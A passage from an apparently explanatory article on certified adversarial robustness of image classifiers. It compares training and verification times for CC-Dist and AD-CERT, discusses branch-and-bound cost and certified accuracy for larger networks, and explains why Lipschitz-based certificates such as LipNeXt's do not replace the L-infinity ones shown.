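| CC-Dist | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.6 hours | 4.5 hours | 30 hours |
| CC-Dist | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.6 hours | 4.6 hours | 3 hours |
| CC-Dist | TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 9.6 hours | 15 hours | 77 hours |
| CC-Dist | ImageNet64, 1/255 | 30 hours | 90 hours | 336 hours |
| AD-CERT | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | – | 7.4 hours | 73 hours |
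| AD-CERT | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | – | 4.4 hours | 10 hours |
| AD-CERT | TinyImageNet, 1/255 | – | 25 hours | 43 hours |

Verification now takes longer than training, except for CC-Dist at 8/255. In 2018, training on the bound was the slow part. Current methods train with intervals, which are quick to compute, and leave more of the work to branch and bound. Branch and bound takes an average of 11 seconds per CIFAR-10 test image for CC-Dist at 2/255 and 24 seconds per ImageNet64 image.

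The time per image varies widely around these averages, because both teams start branch and bound only for images that attacks and quicker bounds leave undecided. Melis and colleagues let it run for up to 400 seconds per image.

De Palma acknowledges that such verifiers are too slow to check individual inputs in real time, so Wong and Kolter's test-time flag cannot be used for many of the images on which these networks can be certified. The problem is smaller at 8/255, where training puts more weight on intervals. An MTL-IBP network with α = 0.5 had a certified accuracy of 34.61% under interval arithmetic alone, compared with the 35.44% that the method reached with branch and bound.

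### Larger networks

Nearly all the ReLU results in the accuracy table come from seven-layer networks. De Palma also trained an 18-layer residual network with CC-Dist, which reached 74.01% standard and 53.63% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The certified figure is not comparable with the seven-layer network's 64.43%, because the branch-and-bound software did not support the larger network and De Palma had to certify it with plain CROWN.

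Verification software can analyse much larger networks than these, although this doesn't mean that such networks can be trained to high certified accuracy. De Palma and colleagues note that the software could already handle networks the size of VGG16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters.

The largest certified networks use Lipschitz designs. *LipNeXt* (2026) scales this approach to billions of parameters, but its certificates cover perturbations of limited Euclidean length, with radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255 on CIFAR-10. Changing all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 2/255 produces a perturbation with a Euclidean length of about 0.43, slightly more than the largest radius of about 0.42, so these certificates cannot replace the ones in the table.
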